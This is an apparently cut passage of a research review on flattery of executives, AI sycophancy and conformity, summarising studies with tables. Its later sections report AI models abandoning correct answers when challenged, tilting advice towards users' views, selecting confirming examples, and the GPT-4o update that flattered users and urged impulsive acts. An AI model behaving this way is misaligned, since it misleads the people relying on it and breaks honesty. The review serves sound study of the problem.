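- **Self-enhancement** was the gap between the executive's rating of his or her own strategic judgment and leadership and the average rating from colleagues. Both used a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best".
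- **Strategic change** combined changes over the next two years in spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads, in debt, and in the range of markets the company served.
- **Performance** combined stock returns, return on assets and the ratio of market value to book value, all compared with the company's industry.

For each link, the paper gives a t value, which can be multiplied by the standard error to get the estimated coefficient. One unit is about one standard deviation on every scale except strategic change, where it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

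| Link | Simple correlation | Coefficient in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Status and flattery received | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Flattery and self-enhancement | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement and strategic change, at average performance | −0.26 (all companies) | −0.39 |
| Self-enhancement and strategic change, at performance one standard deviation below average | not reported | −1.02 |
| Strategic change and later performance | not reported | 0.28 |

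The link between status and flattery was stronger when the colleagues had low status themselves, presumably because they had more to gain from the chief executive's favour.

Strategic change depended on self-enhancement and performance together. If *E* is self-enhancement and *L* is how far performance falls below average, both in standard deviations, the relevant part of the model is roughly:

strategic change = 0.15*L* − 0.39*E* − 0.64(*E* × *L*)

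For an executive with average self-enhancement (*E* = 0), poor performance goes with slightly more change. For an executive one standard deviation above average (*E* = 1), it goes with less change, and the figure falls from −0.39 at an average company to −0.88 at one that is doing badly.

Multiplying the links gives the effect of the whole chain on a company that is already one standard deviation below average:

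0.46 × (−1.02) × 0.28 ≈ −0.13

Flattery that is one standard deviation higher is therefore associated with later performance 0.13 standard deviations lower. This modest effect matches Park and colleagues' estimate for the full path.

Their most quoted result is that, at companies performing badly, one standard deviation more flattery than average made a chief executive 64% more likely to lose the job. The paper gives no baseline, so it is unclear how many dismissals this means. If 5 in 100 such executives would otherwise have lost their jobs, the number would rise to about 8. The estimate also depends on every earlier link in the chain, and the sample excludes executives who left within three years of the survey, so it misses the quickest dismissals.

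Executives who received more flattery heard about as much negative information on performance, competitors and the progress of their strategy as other executives did, so flattery did not seem to work by keeping bad news from them. If the researchers are right, flattered executives instead blamed poor results on the economy, or on subordinates for badly carrying out what they saw as a good strategy. A leader can therefore receive complete and accurate reports and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

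Praise in the press made less difference than flattery from colleagues. Favourable coverage seemed to make executives less likely to change strategy, but the effect disappeared once the model included flattery from colleagues. The researchers suggest that executives respect the opinions of fellow executives more than those of journalists. It is unclear whether praise from an AI system would be more like praise from a colleague or from a journalist.

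### Did the flattery cause the overconfidence?

The study is observational, since nobody assigned some chief executives to receive more flattery than others. Its measures of flattery and self-enhancement are also a problem, because both draw on the same colleagues' opinions.

Suppose two chief executives each receive four compliments a year and rate themselves well above average. The first one's colleagues privately agree with that rating, so their compliments are sincere and the survey records no flattery and no self-enhancement. The second one's colleagues think he is mediocre, so the survey counts the same four compliments as exaggerated and shows a large gap between his rating and theirs. Across many such pairs, flattery and self-enhancement would rise together even if no compliment had ever changed what an executive thought.

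Park and colleagues did control for colleagues' private opinions, but only when they predicted strategic change and dismissal. The model has no such control where it predicts self-enhancement, which is where the problem arises. Fortunately, the paper's correlations allow a direct check. If low opinions were driving both measures, colleagues' opinions would have a clear negative correlation with each. The actual correlations are −0.03 with flattery and 0.04 with self-enhancement. The correlation between flattery and self-enhancement with opinion held constant is:

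[0.24 − (−0.03 × 0.04)] ÷ √[(1 − 0.03²)(1 − 0.04²)] ≈ 0.24

The adjustment makes no difference. The near-zero correlation between colleagues' ratings and self-enhancement is a little surprising, because self-enhancement is calculated by subtracting those ratings. It implies that executives whom colleagues rated higher also rated themselves higher by about the same amount. Colleagues may have been guarded in what they wrote about a powerful person, but their ratings were informative, because those who rated a chief executive highly were more likely to recommend him or her for a board seat later.

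The researchers also repeated the analysis using the chief executives' own counts of the compliments they had received, and got the same results. These counts have a different weakness, since a vain executive might both remember more compliments and rate himself more highly. But getting the same results both ways makes it less likely that either weakness explains them.

Overconfidence might also cause flattery, if colleagues learn that a self-important boss enjoys it. The researchers had ratings from two consecutive years for 313 of the executives, and the results barely changed when they controlled for earlier self-enhancement in this group. The results also did not change with controls for narcissism and for wanting deference from others, and the researchers found no sign that high-status executives had surrounded themselves with lower-status people who would flatter them.

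These checks make the causal explanation more believable, but they can't rule out unmeasured causes. An executive who speaks with great certainty might draw agreement from colleagues, become surer of himself over the year, and be slow to change his strategy, even if the compliments had no effect.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The model's coefficient for flattery and self-enhancement is almost twice the simple correlation, even though flattery is the model's only predictor of self-enhancement, and the paper does not explain the difference. The correlation is the safer guide, and it implies that flattery accounts for only about 6% of the variation in self-enhancement (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Using it instead of the coefficient would cut the estimated effect of flattery on later performance from 0.13 to about 0.07 standard deviations.

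The counts deserve some caution. Executives and colleagues agreed closely about how often the compliments had occurred, with an average score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is remarkable for memories covering a whole year, especially if people often flatter without realising it. The executives also counted compliments while the colleagues counted exaggerated ones, so if the numbers matched, nearly every compliment was exaggerated.

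Flattery likely makes some chief executives more overconfident, though probably not by much on average. Experiments like Chan and Sengupta's show that flattery can change people's reactions, but they involved shoppers' attitudes to a store. Park and colleagues studied real executives and their decisions but could not show cause and effect. Their study also had no comparison group of ordinary people, so it cannot show whether chief executives are easier or harder to sway than anyone else. It better supports the idea that status increases exposure to flattery, since executives with higher status received more of it.

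Most of the flattery in the study came from directors and from managers at other companies. They did not work for the chief executive, but many of them could still benefit from a recommendation. Subordinates were a small share of the potential flatterers for most executives, and the results held without them. Boyer's *Warning to CEOs*, a university press release about the study, opens with subordinates praising their boss, and in it Stern recommends seeking the views of colleagues who are not subordinates, which doesn't quite fit these findings. Stern also recommends asking candid people whose jobs don't depend on the chief executive. That is better advice, as long as those people don't want anything else from the chief executive either.

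### Costs that leaders do not see

Flatterers may come to resent the person they flatter. Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald studied this in a 2017 paper, *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, and summarised it in an article for LSE. They argue that most people want to think of themselves as honest, independent and successful on merit. Exaggerated praise conflicts with this self-image because it is a little dishonest, acknowledges dependence on the boss, and is a political way to get ahead. Managers who flatter therefore think less of themselves and blame the chief executive for it.

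Some managers who flatter their chief executive take revenge by criticising her to journalists. Because journalists usually protect their sources, she may never learn who did it, and she has little reason to suspect managers who are pleasant to her face. She can therefore misjudge her support as well as her ability. Managers who seem to back her strategy may suddenly call for her replacement.

According to Quartz, the study covered 3,895 relationships between chief executives and senior managers over three years, as well as journalists the executives had spoken to. Flattery was associated with greater resentment, which nearly doubled managers' criticism of their boss. According to the abstract, which UC Davis reproduces, flattery may be especially likely to cause resentment when the chief executive is a woman or belongs to a racial minority.

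Quartz reports that resentment rose by 1.5 to 2 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of ingratiation, which is hard to believe. Answers between 1 and 5 can have a standard deviation of at most about 2, so even the lower figure would imply a correlation of at least 0.75, which would be extraordinary for a survey of this kind. It is also uncertain whether ingratiation causes resentment, since a manager who already resents the boss might flatter her to hide it. And because Westphal worked on both this study and the one on overconfidence, using similar surveys of executives, the two are not fully independent evidence.

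INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery*, written by the editor of the journal that published the paper, lists several things that weakened the link between flattery and resentment, including friendship with the chief executive, a similar background, and good company results. The article also describes the case of Albert Dunlap, who ran the appliance maker Sunbeam and whom American regulators sued for accounting fraud in 2001. Dunlap was known for intimidating his managers, who may have thought it safest to flatter him, and they were quick to help the investigators. The case fits the theory, but the intimidation and the fraud accusations also gave the managers reasons to talk, whether or not they had flattered him.

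Colleagues who watch the flattery can also become resentful, particularly if they see it rewarded. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often concluded that a leader who granted favours to a flatterer had naively fallen for the flattery. They then saw the leader as less competent, felt less committed to him or her, and thought the organisation less fair.

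The effect on how warm the leader seemed was mixed. Granting a favour looks generous, and it could make a leader seem warmer to observers who did not know them. Established leaders got no such benefit, perhaps because observers who knew the setting could more easily see whom the favour had harmed.

These studies measured the leader's reputation, so they don't show that the leader had actually been fooled. A chief executive might see through the flattery and still promote the flatterer as the best candidate. Observers also have biases. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that observers can react badly even to a compliment that seems sincere, because they compare themselves with the person who received it. Their suspicion is useful evidence of flattery, but it may partly reflect envy.

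Still, bystanders are better placed than the leader to notice a pattern, such as every promotion going to someone who praised the new strategy. They may not tell her, because they have watched her reward people for agreeing with her, and telling her that she is easily flattered would put their own promotion at risk.

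## AI systems that agree with their users

Colleagues who flatter a chief executive usually want something from her, such as a recommendation for a board seat. AI systems are often sycophantic too, but largely because of how companies train them.

### Three forms of sycophancy

An AI system may give up a correct answer when the user objects to it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

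An AI system may also tilt its advice towards what the user already thinks. The same assistants commented more favourably on a poem or an argument if the user had said they liked it. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used AI models to play users with different politics. Although these simulated users never named their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users.

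An AI system may approve of what the user has done. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes someone who asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

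If a minister asks an AI assistant about a tax cut she has already announced, the assistant might withdraw a correct cost estimate when she objects, or give her four arguments for the cut and only one against. It might also tell her it was brave to announce the cut without consulting the treasury.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured all three forms in GPT-5.4-mini, a recent small model. They tested it with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions about how agreeable to be.

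| Instructions to the model | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Replies to personal questions that affirmed the user | Disputes in which it told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 50.1% | 19.4% |
| None | 59.6% | 78.4% | 24.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 44.7% | 94.3% | 40.7% |
| Agree even when the facts are against it | 8.7% | 94.3% | 62.7% |

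The instructions made almost no difference to accuracy on questions where the user expressed no view, so they did not make the model less knowledgeable. They also affected the forms of sycophancy differently. The two most agreeable versions affirmed users equally often, but one of them kept far more of its correct answers. With no instructions, the model was at least as ready to praise work that the user liked as it was when told to please. A minister who tests an assistant by disputing a fact therefore learns little about whether it will criticise her plans. (GPT-4o graded many of these replies, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgment.)

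### How training on approval produces sycophancy

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further on ratings of its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new replies. The company then adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score highly. If raters sometimes prefer agreement to correction, the reward model learns that preference too.

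Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Take a question in which the user has stated a false belief, and suppose that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another. Their result then reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]^β

Here *p* is how often raters prefer the agreeing reply, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. After training, the model would agree 27% of the time with β = 1 and 66% of the time with β = 5. Strong training can therefore make a model agree much more often even when raters only mildly prefer agreement. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief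 before training would change very little, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than correct replies. When the researchers generated several replies to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies. On the remaining questions, the same method reduced sycophancy.

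How strongly raters prefer agreement is less clear. In 15,000 comparisons, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on the chance that raters would prefer a reply, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) went further by separating warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. They examined three sets of human ratings and compared how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in ratings collected by Anthropic and by 8.6 in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. It led by 1.5 points in Community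 Alignment, which used raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right.

When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment showed a slight preference against them. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be worst in that arrangement, because people reward replies that share their mistakes. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence for the conjecture.

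Sycophancy can also have causes other than human ratings. Some companies use AI models as raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that instructing such a rater to emphasise values like supportiveness, which they had deliberately chosen as likely to increase sycophancy, made a small model slightly more sycophantic. Giving models a profile of the user had a larger effect, raising unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Personal details did little to make AI systems more persuasive in the persuasion experiments, but they may do more to make a system agree with its user. This is a reason for concern about an assistant that remembers a minister's past conversations.

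### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

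Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on automated tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. User approval had probably helped to cause the sycophancy, which made it a poor test for the problem.

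### What approval does to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirmed users' actions in response to 11,587 messages. The messages included requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

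This appears to be a difference in percentage points. People approved of the user's action in 39% of the advice cases, and The Decoder reports that the models' approval rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average gap on these questions was 48 points, so the models would have approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

The models also approved of the user's conduct in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful cases. The rate for the Reddit cases ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so AI systems don't inevitably approve this often.

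For the advice questions and harmful acts, these rates cover only the minority of replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The researchers chose Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate for those posts was zero by design.

In three experiments, the researchers then compared people who received approving replies with people who received disapproving ones. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

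| Situation | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own past dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in real disputes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. Even there, approval increased the feeling of being in the right by about a quarter. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

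Participants preferred the approving replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described the approving system as objective or fair, although it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the experiment with labels, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

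### Agreeable advice that still improved choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. In one task, participants chose how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. They first said whether they leaned towards more jobs or fewer, then decided straight away or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The study included about 10,000 conversations.

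Across 30 tasks, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people who first leaned opposite ways closer together. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's first leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in every task. Without a chat, the two camps' average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the chatbot cut this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the camps to move apart.

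Some participants talked to a version of the AI instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. This raised the share of considerations supporting that leaning to 77%, and the gap between the camps was about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore did affect people, but at its normal level the useful parts of the advice outweighed its effect.

A likely reason is that people already know the arguments for what they want to do. Someone who leans towards taking many counting jobs has probably thought about the money but may have forgotten how boring the tenth job will be. One objection they had overlooked can then matter more than several supporting arguments they already knew. Participants may also have given less weight to the chatbot's encouragement, as employers do with high grades from a school that gives them to everyone.

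Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and about 65% were less sycophantic than the standard version of the experiment's chatbot.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from what each study used for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply. Approval may have made people more stubborn, and disapproval may have made them more apologetic, but the experiments cannot separate these effects. Conlon and Schwardmann could compare a chatbot with no advice. When they compared their two chatbots, the more sycophantic one left the camps 0.18 standard deviations further apart. Both studies therefore found that a more sycophantic system leaves people closer to their original position than a less sycophantic one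 does.

The advice also differed in content. In the choice tasks, more than a third of the considerations went against the participant's leaning. Approving replies to someone in a dispute often left out the other person's point of view, which was the information the recipient most needed.

The subject probably matters as well. Most people want to believe that they treat others decently, so admitting fault in a quarrel is more painful than changing an investment. The choice tasks did include moral ones, such as sharing money with a stranger, and the chatbot brought the camps closer together on those too. But people can choose how much to give without admitting they did wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could do more harm when a decision involves a person's identity or ego. This is plausible, but neither study tested both kinds of question on the same people.

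Leaders face both kinds. A minister choosing between two contractors she has never met is in much the same position as a participant in the choice tasks. If she asks whether to abandon a reform that carries her name, she is also asking whether she was wrong to champion it. The flattered chief executives studied by Park, Westphal and Stern seemed to get questions of this second kind wrong, because they stuck with their own failing strategies.

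### How selected evidence creates false confidence

An AI system that selects evidence to suit its user can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and said how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another example.

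Examples that a chatbot picks because they fit a user's guess are no evidence for that guess. Suppose the user guesses that the rule is even numbers rising by two, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. Suppose also that 100 sequences fit the true rule and only 10 of those also fit the guess. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences the rule allowed, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would have been 1 in 10 under the guess and 1 in 100 under the true rule. The example would then have multiplied the odds in favour of the guess by ten, and two such examples would have turned even odds into 100 to 1.

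When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about examples, only 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. Warm praise did not seem to be the main problem, since 11.8% succeeded with a chatbot told to validate their thinking enthusiastically. The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, and more people in the random-sequence group left before the end. Participants also had little to go on in the puzzle except the chatbot's examples, whereas the chatbot in the choice tasks volunteered many objections.

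Long conversations might make the problem worse. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which an AI system affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the system affirms that too. Even an ideal reasoner can become steadily more certain of something false this way.

Selected facts can also make political views more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 3,285 people that short chats with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. Flattery similarly inflates chief executives' opinions of themselves.

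In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) explains that the third experiment separated facts from validation by comparing chatbots that gave facts on one side of the issue with chatbots that only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Similarly, in the choice tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the amount of flattery did.

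These political effects came from chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes. Naveed and Fain also studied 200 people who discussed policy with the four versions of their model, and found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions. Ordinary sycophancy in a short political chat may therefore have little effect, at least on people who already know the arguments.

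### Is an AI flatterer worse than a human one?

People are suspicious of a compliment when the person who gives it has something to gain. An AI system can't gain a promotion by agreeing with its user, so its agreement can look like an independent opinion. Rathje and colleagues found that people thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and those that disagreed were highly biased. The company behind a chatbot gains if users enjoy it and come back, but nothing in the conversation reminds users of this.

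Colleagues may notice that a deputy praises everything a minister proposes, but they won't see her AI assistant doing the same in a private chat. A human flatterer has to work out what she wants to hear, whereas she often tells the assistant what she thinks when she asks her question. She can also consult it about any draft or doubt at any hour, including late at night when nobody else is there to disagree.

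Praise that everyone receives should carry little weight. Suppose a chief executive thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good. If her finance director praises 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, his praise should raise her estimate to 80%. If an AI assistant praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, its praise should raise her estimate only to 51%. The assistant's compliment also isn't a favour she might feel obliged to return, and it doesn't show that someone she respects admires her. Because she can't reward the assistant with a seat on the board, its flattery doesn't cause the resentment that colleagues feel when flattery is rewarded.

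Whether people discount AI praise in this way is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as coming from an AI reduced people's trust in it but not its effect on them. In the choice tasks, the chatbot narrowed the gap between the camps more among frequent AI users, who may have learned to discount its flattery. But people who named flattery as a major drawback of AI did no better than others. A single user also finds it hard to discount praise for her own plans because she doesn't see the AI praising everyone else's just as warmly.

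Companies seem to have little reason to make their assistants more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one. Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in satisfaction, trust or perceived respect from making their model more agreeable, but their participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The instructions for that version also changed its tone, which participants may have disliked more than its honesty. Either way, a company that judges its assistants by user approval has a reason to keep them about as agreeable as they are.

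Praise from an AI system is probably a weaker social reward than praise from a colleague. Biased advice is the greater concern for leaders, because the assistant that praises a strategy may also summarise the evidence for it.

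## Conformity to groups of people and of AI systems

A minister who distrusts her AI assistant can ask two other assistants, or her officials, the same question. If they all give the same answer, she will probably feel more certain. Whether that certainty is justified depends on how they came to agree.

### Two reasons to follow a group

People go along with a group partly because its members may know better and partly because they don't want to stand out. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) called the first informational influence and the second normative influence. A defence minister who drops an objection because three generals have seen intelligence that she hasn't is responding to informational influence. If she drops it for fear of looking timid in front of them, the influence is normative. Informational influence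 makes people more accurate when the others know more. Normative influence doesn't have this benefit, and it may change what people say without changing what they believe.

Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity and described them for general readers in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955). Male students had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but all except one of the students in each group were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that the real participants repeated the wrong answer on 32% of these rounds, and that three-quarters of them did so at least once. When the group answered correctly, the real participants were right 99% of the time.

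A single confederate who gave the right answer cut the error rate to about 5%. This ally may have made dissent less embarrassing or reassured participants that they were seeing the lines correctly, so the result is compatible with both kinds of influence.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two in an experiment with 101 students. Some judged the lines face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, supposedly anonymously. The researchers told some of the hidden students that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. In the other two set-ups, some students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers, on a sheet that nobody would collect. Each student faced 24 rounds in which everyone else was wrong.

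| Situation | Errors matching the group | Errors after writing down one's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 of 24 (30%) | 1.7 of 24 (7%) |
| Anonymous | 5.9 of 24 (25%) | 1.4 of 24 (6%) |
| Anonymous, competing as a team | 12.5 of 24 (52%) | not tested |

Anonymity reduced errors only slightly, which suggests that many students treated the others' answers as evidence. But some students hadn't understood that their own answers were anonymous, so normative influence may explain some of the remaining errors.

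The team result is more worrying for leaders. Errors doubled even though every mistake hurt the team's chances, and 7 of the 15 team members mentioned feeling obligated to the others. A cabinet or a company board is more like this team than like a row of strangers. Each of these situations had only 11 to 15 students, but the differences are large.

Writing an answer on paper first removed about three-quarters of the errors. Writing helped less when students used a pad and erased each answer afterwards. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students had treated the sheet of paper as a public commitment, although nobody was going to read it.

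### How well the findings have held up

In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies that used Asch's line task or variations on it. Adetula and colleagues report that conformity had declined over the decades and was higher in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on group harmony. Adding confederates beyond three or four made little difference. Only 17 of the studies came from outside the United States and Europe, so the cultural comparison rests on little evidence.

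In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader report that the 44 studies that followed Asch's procedure most closely had an average error rate of 25%. For their own replication, they recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus in Switzerland and seated each one with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Participants who weren't paid for correct answers went along with 33% of the wrong ones, close to Asch's result. Those who received a Swiss franc for each correct answer had an error rate of 25%.

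Leaders usually have far more reason to be right than a franc provides, but higher stakes don't always make people more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. The study had only 90 participants, and other research on payment has produced mixed results. Still, the pattern makes sense if people conform partly for information, because people who badly want to be right but can't work out the answer have good reason to consider what others think. This may apply to ministers, whose decisions are often both important and hard.

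Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. The confederates unanimously answered yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. When they said yes, 72% of participants agreed that unions should have more power, compared with 29% when they said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Assuming nobody contradicted the group just to be different, about 38% of participants, on average, would have given whichever answer the group gave. No participants answered the political questions alone, so the study cannot show how far a unanimous yes or no moved people from their usual opinions.

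The participants were students with an average age of 23, who sat among strangers and answered general questions they may rarely have thought about. A minister has usually defended her views in public, which should make her less likely to conform, but she also has to keep working with the people she contradicts, which may have the opposite effect. Intelligence, self-esteem and most of the personality traits measured in this study did not clearly predict who conformed. The tests were short and may have missed real differences, but they give no reason to assume that an intelligent, self-assured leader is immune.

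### Power and conformity

Having power may protect people from conforming. In *Power reduces the press of the situation*, Galinsky and colleagues (2008) asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. The students then did a dull word task and rated how interesting and enjoyable it was on a scale from 1 to 11. The rating sheet already showed ten ratings that the researchers had made up, with an average of 9.75.

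| What students did first | Made-up ratings on the sheet? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 8.56 |
| Nothing | Yes | 9.59 |
| Wrote about lacking power | Yes | 9.55 |
| Wrote about having power | Yes | 8.68 |

The made-up ratings raised students' own ratings by about a point, but students who had just remembered having power were almost unaffected. This is weak evidence against the premise that holding office does not protect leaders, because only 42 students remained in the analysis, about ten in each group, and the difference between the two writing groups barely reached statistical significance. Spending a few minutes remembering a moment of power is also very different from running a ministry for years.

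Whether it is right to ignore a group also depends on the task. The student knows best whether she enjoyed a word task, so she was right to ignore the other ratings. A minister would be showing the same independence, but making a mistake, if she ignored eight engineers who all thought a bridge was unsafe.

A leader who never conforms can still be misled when other people conform to her. Suppose a minister opens a meeting by saying she wants to close a rail depot, and eight officials agree. Some may be feigning agreement, as many colleagues of chief executives do. Others may sincerely change their minds because she sounds confident and they assume she has seen figures they haven't. If all eight would have agreed with whatever she said, she has learned nothing about the depot. Power could make this problem worse, because the less she defers to the group, the more likely it is that any agreement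 comes from the group deferring to her.

The line experiments cannot show how strongly people conform to a boss, because they tested students among other students. They suggest, though, that the order of speaking matters. Asch's participants answered after hearing the group, and those in the later experiment who recorded their own answers before hearing the group made far fewer errors. A minister who gives her opinion first puts her officials in much the same position as Asch's participants.

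### Do people conform to groups of AI agents?

In the experiments described here, an AI agent is a chatbot or other program that gives its own opinion or advice. A company can run several agents at little cost and give each a different name and face. It is less clear whether people treat them as a group, since AI systems can't exclude anyone socially.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All participants heard the same prepared arguments, either from a single agent or divided among several, so any difference between the groups should have come from the number of agents, not the number of arguments.

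When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved people about half a point towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one agent moved slightly away from its position. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than one, and when the researchers looked at each topic separately, only the video-game discussion showed a difference. With about 31 people in each group and many comparisons, the advantage of three agents might be due to chance. Song and colleagues suggest instead that five opponents felt so pushy that some participants resisted.

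Participants felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, though they did not find the agents' opinions more informative. One said the five agents were like a high school clique. This looks like normative influence, which is surprising given that the participants knew they were talking to AI. A host agent encouraged it by sometimes announcing that the others all agreed. Participants who talked with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and the younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

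*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a larger study, with 348 people in Japan, that used questions with right answers. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions and could revise each one after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its advice. Before seeing the advice, participants were right about 64% of the time.

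Asch's finding about allies seems to hold for AI too. The table shows how often participants kept a correct answer when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong.

| Prediction | All three AI advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
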